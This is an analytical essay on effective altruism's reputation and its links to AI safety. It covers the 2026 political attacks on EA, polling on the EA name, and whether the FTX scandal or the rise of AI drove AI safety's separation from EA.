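Opponents of AI regulation also used the label. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group led by Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an essay against the bill, claimed that almost everyone relevant outside "the Effective Altruism community" had opposed it for months. This was an exaggeration, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did most of the state's legislators,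 though the governor vetoed it. Presenting a bill as an EA project makes its other supporters easier to ignore.

### Attacks from the Pentagon and the White House

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked EA by name in a contract dispute with Anthropic, whose leaders say they aren't effective altruists. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wouldn't accept its terms. Hegseth accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", according to the text of his post in the EA Forum's *Department of War*. He also announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and forbid military contractors to do business with it. Trump announced a government-wide ban on the company's tools, which the Council on Foreign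 Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* calls "legally dubious".

The attacks became much more frequent in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival, and the heads of several leading companies had called for slower development. Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax. The Department of Defense then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, argued that EA-linked organizations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for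 rules that could handicap the United States. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Allies outside the government also criticized EA. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compared EA's "doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a right to make everyone else comply. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts. The adviser whose memo about EA circulated in the White House accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". According to Curi and Caputo, the memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds.

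Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation attacked EA to discredit the public's wider fear of AI before Congress acted on it. EA was also a convenient target because most of its members lean left and some of its causes sound strange.

Some of the critics traced real connections. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, the student journalist Wang (2026) examined a July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits with EA-linked leaders or funders had helped organize it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the industry and that an EA network had helped publicize Coxon's resignation.

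These links make it plausible that people in EA helped spread the warnings, but they don't show that the warnings were wrong or insincere. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. More than a thousand employees signed the letter, and Altman, whose removal many people had blamed on EA, was among those calling for a slowdown.

People on the left also criticized effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the philosophy because it justified their wealth. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", though this donor had invested in an AI company and so had a financial interest in the dispute.

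### Critics who think EA is too close to AI companies

Sacks sees EA as an obstacle to the AI industry, while some people who worry about AI see EA as part of that industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argued that the movement was compromised by its ties to the industry and "too open to handing the future to AI". Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead. In another AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047, a bill Hendrycks helped to write, had treated it as the work of the EA community.

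EA members had been making similar criticisms since 2023. After Altman returned to OpenAI, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that effective altruists had been far too friendly to AI companies and too eager to work for them, and called for a more confrontational approach.

Anthropic's rising value made the problem more pressing. One critic described a loop in which people join AI companies with EA's encouragement, get rich from their shares, and donate to EA-linked organizations, including some that evaluate the same companies. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected the company's stock market listing to bring EA billions of dollars. An evaluator that depends on this money has a reason to be lenient even if everyone involved is honest, though the loop alone doesn't show that any evaluator has been lenient.

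EA can't satisfy both groups of critics. It could placate Sacks by ending its support for AI regulation, but that would confirm Williams's suspicion that it serves the industry. If it broke with the AI companies and campaigned to stop them, it would look even more like the movement Sacks describes.

### Replies from EA

Lawyers had advised EA's leaders to say little after FTX failed, but in 2026 the leaders answered their critics openly. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told the news agency AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), which carried AFP's report, he saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious about EA.

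Robinson agreed that AI safety got the most emphasis but said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health had received much more money for years. He is right about the money, at least at Open Philanthropy, where AI safety had received only a small share of the total. But existential risk got more time than any other cause on the main stage at CEA's conferences in 2023, so an attendee could easily have come away with a different impression.

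Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader or spokesperson, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Other members tried to tell it. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, pointed to an estimated 340,000 lives saved through GiveWell and campaigns against lead paint and the pesticides most often used in suicides. Olvera described people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority, even within AI safety.

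Olvera also wrote that AI safety was becoming a separate movement, with its own training programs and many recruits who had joined because of AI rather than EA. But many people working on these problems would rather not be called "AI safety" either, so people who leave EA for AI safety may still have an unpopular label.

MacAskill's proposal in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* could make Robinson's message harder to get across. He argues that EA should take on the mission of helping society through the arrival of AGI, and that this should include much more than traditional AI safety, such as work on the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Concern for AI welfare is close to what the memo's writer mocked as caring about "possible machine minds over Americans". MacAskill may be right that these problems are neglected, but anyone who already thinks EA is mainly about AI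 would probably take his plan as confirmation.

### What polls show about the name

Rethink Priorities polled American adults about EA in 2024 and 2025, before Pentagon officials began attacking EA. *Pulse 2024* reports the results of the first poll, and about 5,600 people took part in the second.

| | July to September 2024 | February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have heard of EA | 12% | 12% |
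| Could explain it at least vaguely | 2% | 1–2% |
| Positive, among those who could explain it | 51–70% | 65–70% |
| Negative, among those who could explain it | 22–38% | 20–28% |
| Had heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |
| Had heard of Bankman-Fried | 22% | 20% |

The ranges for positive and negative opinions depend on how good an explanation of EA Rethink Priorities required. It didn't count everyone who claimed to have heard of EA, because 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Only 1–2% really knew of EA, so the opinions in the second poll come from roughly 50 to 110 people, and the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

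The researchers also gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short description of it. In 2025, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. This was slightly worse than in 2024, and the fall was largest among Republicans. Only 50% of Republicans responded positively, compared with 67% of Democrats. EA's ideas already appealed less to Republicans than to Democrats a year before Hegseth attacked it, even among people who had never heard the name.

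Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the attacks did little to ease public concern about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These answers don't show what people thought of EA, since someone can be afraid of AI and still believe effective altruists are cultish or self-interested.

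It is too early to tell how the attacks have affected recruitment. Robinson told AFP in November, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at a New York conference held a month after the Pentagon's post. But conference attendees mostly like EA already, and many would have planned to attend before September. University groups should provide better evidence, because they recruit students who have no attachment to the movement. Rethink Priorities' latest published satisfaction figures are from 2024, so they can't show whether the events of 2026 affected members' trust.

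### How critics use FTX

Curi and Caputo noticed that the White House memo mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to any of its complaints about animals or digital minds. Strom (2026) named him in the headline of an article on a conservative website, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. Torres, who attacks EA from a very different direction, lists Bankman-Fried first among the reasons to dislike it, and Gyauch-Lewis's article in *The New Republic* opens with the collapse of FTX.

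Some of the links are remote. Wang notes that Page Hedley, who leads one of the nonprofits behind the employees' letter, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But by Wang's own account, Hedley was there from 2024 to 2025, and the fund's staff had resigned in November 2022. This is stigma by association, as in the Hollywood blacklist, because Hedley's only connection to Bankman-Fried in this chain is having later worked for an organization that once took FTX's money.

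Bankman-Fried is useful to EA's critics partly because he is much better known than EA. In the 2025 poll, about one in five Americans had heard of him, while at most one in fifty could explain effective altruism. A writer introducing EA to a general audience can start with a criminal whom many readers already recognize. People who knew of both EA and FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only of EA. This doesn't prove that FTX lowered their opinion, because people who follow the news closely may have had other reasons to be critical.

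A student who reads one of these articles and then avoids an EA group may not know whether the fraud or the arguments about AI put them off. A survey that asked them to choose would make their reasons look clearer than they are. Critics can also criticize people for trying to distance themselves from the scandal. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* notes that Bankman-Fried's downfall and other scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name, then warns that "the ideas endure" and that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025.

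## Whether the scandals caused the separation

Much of AI safety had moved away from effective altruism (EA) by the time White House officials attacked EA over AI in 2026. Some people think the scandals caused this. Others think the field would have outgrown EA even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. The two groups often mean different things by "separation".

### Three kinds of separation

AI safety can separate from EA in its institutions, its labels, or its people and money:

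- Institutions: AI safety has its own courses, conferences, student groups and grant programs, so someone can build a career in the field without passing through EA.
- Labels: people and organizations in AI safety stop describing themselves as part of EA.
- People and money: the field hires staff who never belonged to EA and raises money from donors with no ties to it.

EA and AI safety have separated most in their institutions. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill describes AI safety as a field with its own institutions and momentum, and says AI safety university groups are often displacing EA ones.

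AI safety has separated least from EA in its people and funding. Coefficient Giving still funds much of AI safety, and when it changed its name, it described EA as a community that shares many of its goals. MacAskill quotes Caleb Parikh's list of 13 influential people working to make advanced AI go well, including Neel Nanda and Holden Karnofsky. Parikh considers them all at least "EA-adjacent", but he chose them from people who had written on the EA Forum, so the list can't show what share of the field has ties to EA.

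"Caused" is ambiguous too. The scandals might have produced a separation that would otherwise never have happened, or they might have hurried along one that was already coming. The stronger claim requires all of these to be true:

- Before November 2022, EA and AI safety were not already moving apart.
- The people who built the new institutions or dropped the name did so because of the scandals.
- Progress in AI would not have been enough to separate them.
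- Other causes that shared EA's scandals also moved away from it.

The weaker claim can be true even if the separation began earlier, as long as the scandals made people move faster.

### Proposals made before FTX failed

People were proposing separation years before FTX's bankruptcy. Someone who had written about the idea before then, apparently the London organizer David Nash, replied to *Update on cause area focus working group*, the report of Open Philanthropy's 2023 working group. The commenter thought FTX was "a minor influence compared to the increased interest in AI risk", and argued that AI safety was a field in its own right but that hardly anyone was building a movement for it outside EA. The commenter expected AI safety to grow more slowly if people could find it only through "donating 10% and going vegan", and EA to become overcrowded with people who really wanted to discuss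 AI.

Nash's earlier posts support this. *Community vs network* (Nash, 2019) proposed that EA should test new causes, help them grow, and direct people to whichever suited their values and abilities. *Focusing on Career & Cause Movement Building*, which Forum users were citing by early 2021, argued that EA had many groups for people in the same city but few for people in the same profession or cause.

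In June 2022, five months before FTX's bankruptcy, *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* (Nash, 2022) suggested that each cause should have its own version of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many organizations already worked on particular causes, but they usually put research first and community building third or fourth, so they often did it badly or not at all. Nash noted that people interested in AI alignment could get careers advice from AI Safety Support and 80,000 Hours, read an annual review of where to donate, and attend occasional small conferences run by the Future of Life Institute. Animal welfare had its own charity evaluator and careers service. Nash couldn't think of any comparable organization for biosecurity.

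The organizer of an EA group at Microsoft made a different argument around the end of August 2022, in *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*. The organizer worried about AI and pandemics mainly because they could kill loved ones, and thought most people would find that a better reason to act than the welfare of future generations. The post argued that an altruistic movement couldn't easily recruit people on those grounds, and that people who came to EA to fight poverty might feel tricked when they found people there talking about extinction. It suggested either a new umbrella name, as Google had done with Alphabet, or a separate movement to prevent extinction. It mentioned FTX only in passing, as a funder of work on pandemics.

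A commenter doubted that self-interest could motivate such a movement. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, that the AI safety field can reduce this risk by a tenth, and that one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person's career then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. An altruist would value this at about 7,000 lives, but a selfish person would gain less from it than the commenter expected from 20 minutes of exercise. The organizer accepted this but said self-interest could still persuade voters and governments to take the danger seriously.

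These proposals show that there were good reasons to separate AI safety from EA before the Bankman-Fried scandal, but not that the separation would have happened without it. Nash was only one organizer, and the Microsoft organizer left the work of restructuring the movement to someone else.

Open Philanthropy had more power to act, and it was already dividing its support for the EA community by cause. *New grantmaking program* (Robinson, 2022), posted that February, advertised for someone to run a program for EA projects focused on global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy's existing program for EA community growth would continue. Both programs supported work under the EA name, so Open Philanthropy was not yet moving away from EA.

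### What FTX added

Open Philanthropy's working group was responding to both FTX and progress in AI, but one explains some of its answers better than the other. Progress in AI alone could explain why seven of the eight respondents wanted Open Philanthropy to fund promising AI safety community building generously. Seven also wanted to avoid big media campaigns about EA for the foreseeable future, which is hard to explain without FTX because EA's leaders had welcomed such publicity in August 2022.

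The update says that Open Philanthropy's move toward funding particular causes was "already underway independently". In context, this means that the move didn't depend on the working group, which first met after FTX's bankruptcy. The statement would be true even if Open Philanthropy had started the move in December 2022, so it doesn't show that FTX made no difference.

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, gives the most convincing account of how the scandal and AI combined. In a 2026 essay, Reardon argues that FTX "accelerated two pre-existing trends". The first was professionalization. A student movement can ask its members to give away a tenth of their income, but an organization that needs a good accountant has to offer a normal job and accept people who don't follow EA norms such as avoiding meat. The second was a growing agreement within EA that AI mattered more than anything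 else. Together, these trends made it sensible to try building a conventional AI safety field alongside EA. When FTX failed, Reardon argues, that experiment became the only safe option.

This fits the history of AI safety's institutions. Most of the main training programs are older than FTX's bankruptcy, so the scandal can't have created them, but it gave people already in EA a reason to put their effort there. Reardon relies on his memory of the period, though, and doesn't estimate how much longer the change would have taken without the scandal.

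### Nineteen days

OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so either event could explain almost any trend that changed direction around the end of 2022.

Even better data might not let us divide responsibility between the FTX scandal and the rise of AI. Suppose a student group changed its name in 2023 because FTX had made EA embarrassing and ChatGPT had made AI popular, and would have kept its old name if either had not happened. Suppose another group would have changed its name for either reason alone, so removing just one would have made no difference. It makes no sense to call the scandal 50% responsible in either case.

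Evidence is more useful when it comes from a time when only one of the two forces was strong. The December 2022 survey closed a month after ChatGPT came out, and 38% of respondents were already less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. ChatGPT was too new to have given many people a reason to be embarrassed about EA, so most of that reluctance must have come from FTX.

AI safety's institutions grew fastest from 2024 onward, as AI kept advancing and FTX faded from the news. Kairos became independent in 2024, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in 2025, and applications to Kairos's research program more than doubled within six months in 2026. If the scandal had been the main cause of the separation, the separation should arguably have slowed by then.

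This argument has a weakness. The abuse scandals in the Catholic Church did most of their damage to participation only after several years, so FTX could still have been having delayed effects in 2025. But such effects would not easily explain why thousands of new people applied to a research program, many of them mentioning recent news about AI. Reardon thought that even 80,000 Hours, with its long history in EA, might have changed its focus because AI was accelerating, because it wanted to cut ties with the past after FTX, or both.

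### Why people avoid the name

Matt Reardon's 2025 essay *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, which he labeled "incomplete speculation", tries to explain why prominent people with long histories in EA became so awkward about it. Some of his explanations are modest. People who were students when universities were full of arguments about racism and sexism may have learned to fear guilt by association. Some hired communications experts who gave them timid advice. Others truthfully denied being effective altruists because they privately took the term to mean ruthless utilitarians.

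He thinks the main cause was trauma. Early members had watched a student philosophy club grow into a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it, by his count. In two or three days they lost over half of that money, and the movement's most recognizable figure became notorious around the world. Because EA was the center of their lives, they assumed everyone else saw it as central to the scandal. Prominent members began hiding their links to EA, and others copied them because it seemed shrewd.

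Polling supports part of this account, since very few Americans could explain what EA was, let alone blame it for FTX. Reardon's theory also predicts that the people who had been most committed to EA would distance themselves the most, but no published survey has tested that.

The replies to his essay offered several other explanations:

- Betrayal by leaders: a member since 2012 had stopped using the label before FTX failed, after raising concerns about a popular blogger with CEA staff and others and finding their answers very weak. Another commenter thought the concerns were mistaken. The member replied that people who feel betrayed will pull away whether or not they have the facts right, and suspected that many had felt the same about leaders' handling of Bankman-Fried.
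- Confusion over what EA means: a person who had been interested in EA for only about a year, and had discovered it well after the collapse, agreed with many of its principles but had resolved never to use the label in public. Outsiders, this person thought, would hear "reads a lot of blog posts and probably works in tech or finance".
- Disagreement about AI: people at Anthropic have decided that building very powerful AI can be worth the risk, while much of EA is still arguing about it. Someone who works with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of such systems, had moved away from the label for nearly the opposite reason. This commenter thought that the AI industry had corrupted much of the community.
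- Tactics near power: more people from EA have influence in politics and industry than in 2018, so they have more reason to be guarded about what they think.
- An older habit: many people in Britain who worked on EA's causes didn't call themselves effective altruists even before 2020. They thought of EA as a question about how to do good and saw no need to make it an identity.

Betrayal is still an effect of the scandal, but it should lead to different behavior than shame does. Someone who is ashamed of EA will hide the connection from strangers but may be happy among other members. The member who felt betrayed criticized parts of EA to insiders and became more willing to admit the connection when an outsider mocked EA.

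The tactical explanation partly depends on the scandal. As one commenter pointed out, if EA had an excellent reputation, ambitious people would be eager to associate themselves with it. Tactics can explain why people near power responded to EA's bad reputation, but not how EA got that reputation. FTX was one cause. MacAskill also lists anger on the left about billionaires, on the right about California's AI bill, and in the technology industry about the attempt to remove Altman.

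Asking people why they distance themselves from effective altruism may not show whether the scandals were the cause. One commenter who sometimes used the term "EA adjacent" could think of four possible reasons for doing so: seeing the typical effective altruist as more hardcore, unconsciously tracking status, worrying about future jobs, and wanting the listener to like them. The commenter suspected that people pick whichever reason is most flattering. For example, someone who says they avoid the name to help AI safety may be protecting their own standing.

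The December 2022 survey is strong evidence that FTX caused many people to distance themselves from the label immediately. But FTX is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the replies to Reardon show that some people had stopped using the label earlier and others were too new to have ever used it.

### Lost money and lost reputation

FTX's failure destroyed a large source of funding, which would have hurt AI safety even if nobody had been ashamed. Reardon treats the lost money as part of the trauma, but lost money and lost reputation should have different effects. A group that loses its grant will shrink or close but has no particular reason to change its name, whereas fear of stigma may lead a group to change its name even if its budget is secure.

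Reardon describes a retreat held by a local EA group that had taken a neutral name but kept the same causes. The name change looks more like a response to stigma than to a lack of money, although the group may also have wanted to attract people interested in AI. Reardon partly fictionalized the retreat, so it only illustrates what he thinks was happening.

The lost money probably tied AI safety more closely to EA in one respect, because many researchers and small organizations had to rely again on EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some may have looked for donors elsewhere because money was scarce, but the field still depended on Coefficient Giving in 2026, which suggests that they had limited success.

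AI companies have done more than the scandals to give people in AI safety an income that doesn't depend on EA. MacAskill estimates that a new technical safety researcher at some employers could earn around $1 million a year, including shares in the company. Someone with that offer wouldn't need an EA grant even if FTX had not collapsed.

AI also changed who joined. Reardon guessed that three or four of the about 25 people at his retreat were vegetarian or vegan. At an EA retreat before 2023, he would have expected about 70% to be vegetarian. Almost all the sessions at his retreat were about AI. Longtime members hiding their beliefs wouldn't produce such a change. The newcomers had apparently never shared EA's habits, so no scandal could have driven them out. FTX may still have affected who came by influencing the group's choice of name.

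MacAskill showed his essay to people with long histories in EA who now concentrate on AI. He says they responded with "an intense love of EA" and wanted it to flourish, but were busy. They were his acquaintances, so they were probably fonder of EA than most. Their response still suggests that people can drift out of a movement because they have urgent work elsewhere.

### Causes without an AI boom

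People who work on global poverty and animal welfare went through the same scandals as people in AI safety, but ChatGPT didn't bring many recruits to their fields. If they moved away from EA as much as people in AI safety did, the scandals would look like the main cause of the separation. If they stayed while people in AI safety left, the growing interest in AI after ChatGPT would look like a more important cause than the scandals.

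With good data, comparing AI safety with global health could show how much of the separation the scandals caused. Suppose that 30% of people in AI safety and 20% of people in global health had dropped the effective altruism label by 2025. If the scandals affected both groups equally and nothing else affected global health, about 20 of the 30 percentage points in AI safety would be due to the scandals and 10 to developments in AI. Nobody has published such figures, so the comparison has to rely on scattered evidence.

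In a December 2022 survey, people who prioritized global poverty and mental health were less willing to associate with EA than people who prioritized AI and other threats to humanity's survival. This is the best evidence because it comes from before the AI boom had time to change either group. It suggests that the scandal was enough to put people off the EA label whatever cause they prioritized, and that it didn't put off people in AI safety more than others. But the survey recorded only what people intended to do, with no follow-up on what they did.

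Open Philanthropy's own programs give a second comparison, since two of them dropped "Effective Altruism" from their names. The team that supported longtermist community building was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and later became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, according to Open Philanthropy. The global health program that Robinson had advertised began in July 2022 as "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)". By March 2025 it had become Effective Giving & Careers (Basnak and Snowden, 2025, *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers Program*).

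So both teams dropped the words "effective altruism" from their names, though only one of them worked on AI. This suggests a shared reason, and the FTX scandal is an obvious candidate. But neither team gave it as the reason, and the global health program's change can be explained without it. About 71% of the money the program had committed went to raising donations for effective charities, so "effective giving" described its work better. Two teams at one funder are also a very small sample.

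Most organizations in global health and animal welfare aren't useful for this comparison because they never had "effective altruism" in their names and so couldn't drop it. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators are two examples. Most AI safety organizations never had it in their names either.

The finances of some projects outside AI show that a cause could thrive after the scandal without an AI boom. In the comments on Reardon's 2026 essay, one person claimed that funding for such projects had "dried up". Another listed counterexamples, including Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity. It moved $25 million to charities in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $140 million in 2024. The first commenter then admitted overstating the problem. These figures are consistent with donors still wanting to give effectively while avoiding the EA name, but also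 with donors never having thought about the name.

Global health and animal welfare also differed from AI safety before the scandal:

| | AI safety | Global health and animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Shared EA's scandals | Yes | Yes |
| Lost funding when FTX failed | More | Less |
| Gained recruits from the AI boom | Yes | No |
| Existed as fields before EA | Barely | Yes |

The last row matters most. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) suggested that AI safety should grow among AI researchers until it had the same loose relationship with EA that global health and animal welfare already had. A commenter expected this to happen naturally, because people who care about global development have never needed to join EA and people who care about AI safety would one day not need to either. On this view, AI safety was becoming more like the other causes and would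 have separated from EA without a scandal.

Another commenter estimated that EA spent $400 million on global health in 2021, which would be about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on health aid that year. A disillusioned global health worker could leave EA and stay in the field without founding anything. An AI safety worker in 2022 had far fewer places to work outside EA. Equal disillusionment could therefore have led people to found new institutions in AI safety, while those who left EA in global health did so without a visible "separation".

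After FTX, people also discussed separating other causes. *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (Koehler, 2023) considers an argument for putting more of EA's resources into particular fields, such as global health, farmed animals and AI safety. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours first wrote it as a memo some months before June 2023. Interest in AI alone wouldn't explain why anyone wanted a separate field for farmed animals, but Nash had suggested much the same a year earlier, before the scandal.

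The AI boom also affected global health and animal welfare indirectly, by changing EA. In 2023, organizers told a prospective attendee that only about 10% of people at EA Global in Boston would be focused on global health and development. Another member had heard global health workers at EA conferences wonder whether the events were still for them. In March 2025, Basnak and Snowden reported on the EA Forum that EA's growing focus on catastrophic risks was creating difficulties for projects in global health and wellbeing.

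A malaria researcher who stopped mentioning EA in 2024 might have done so because of Bankman-Fried or because EA now seemed to be about AI. One commenter on Reardon's 2026 essay, who worked on something other than AI, still wanted to use evidence and reason to do a lot of good, but thought people like them got less out of EA, professionally and socially, than they had in 2022. The commenter blamed the movement's turn to AI.
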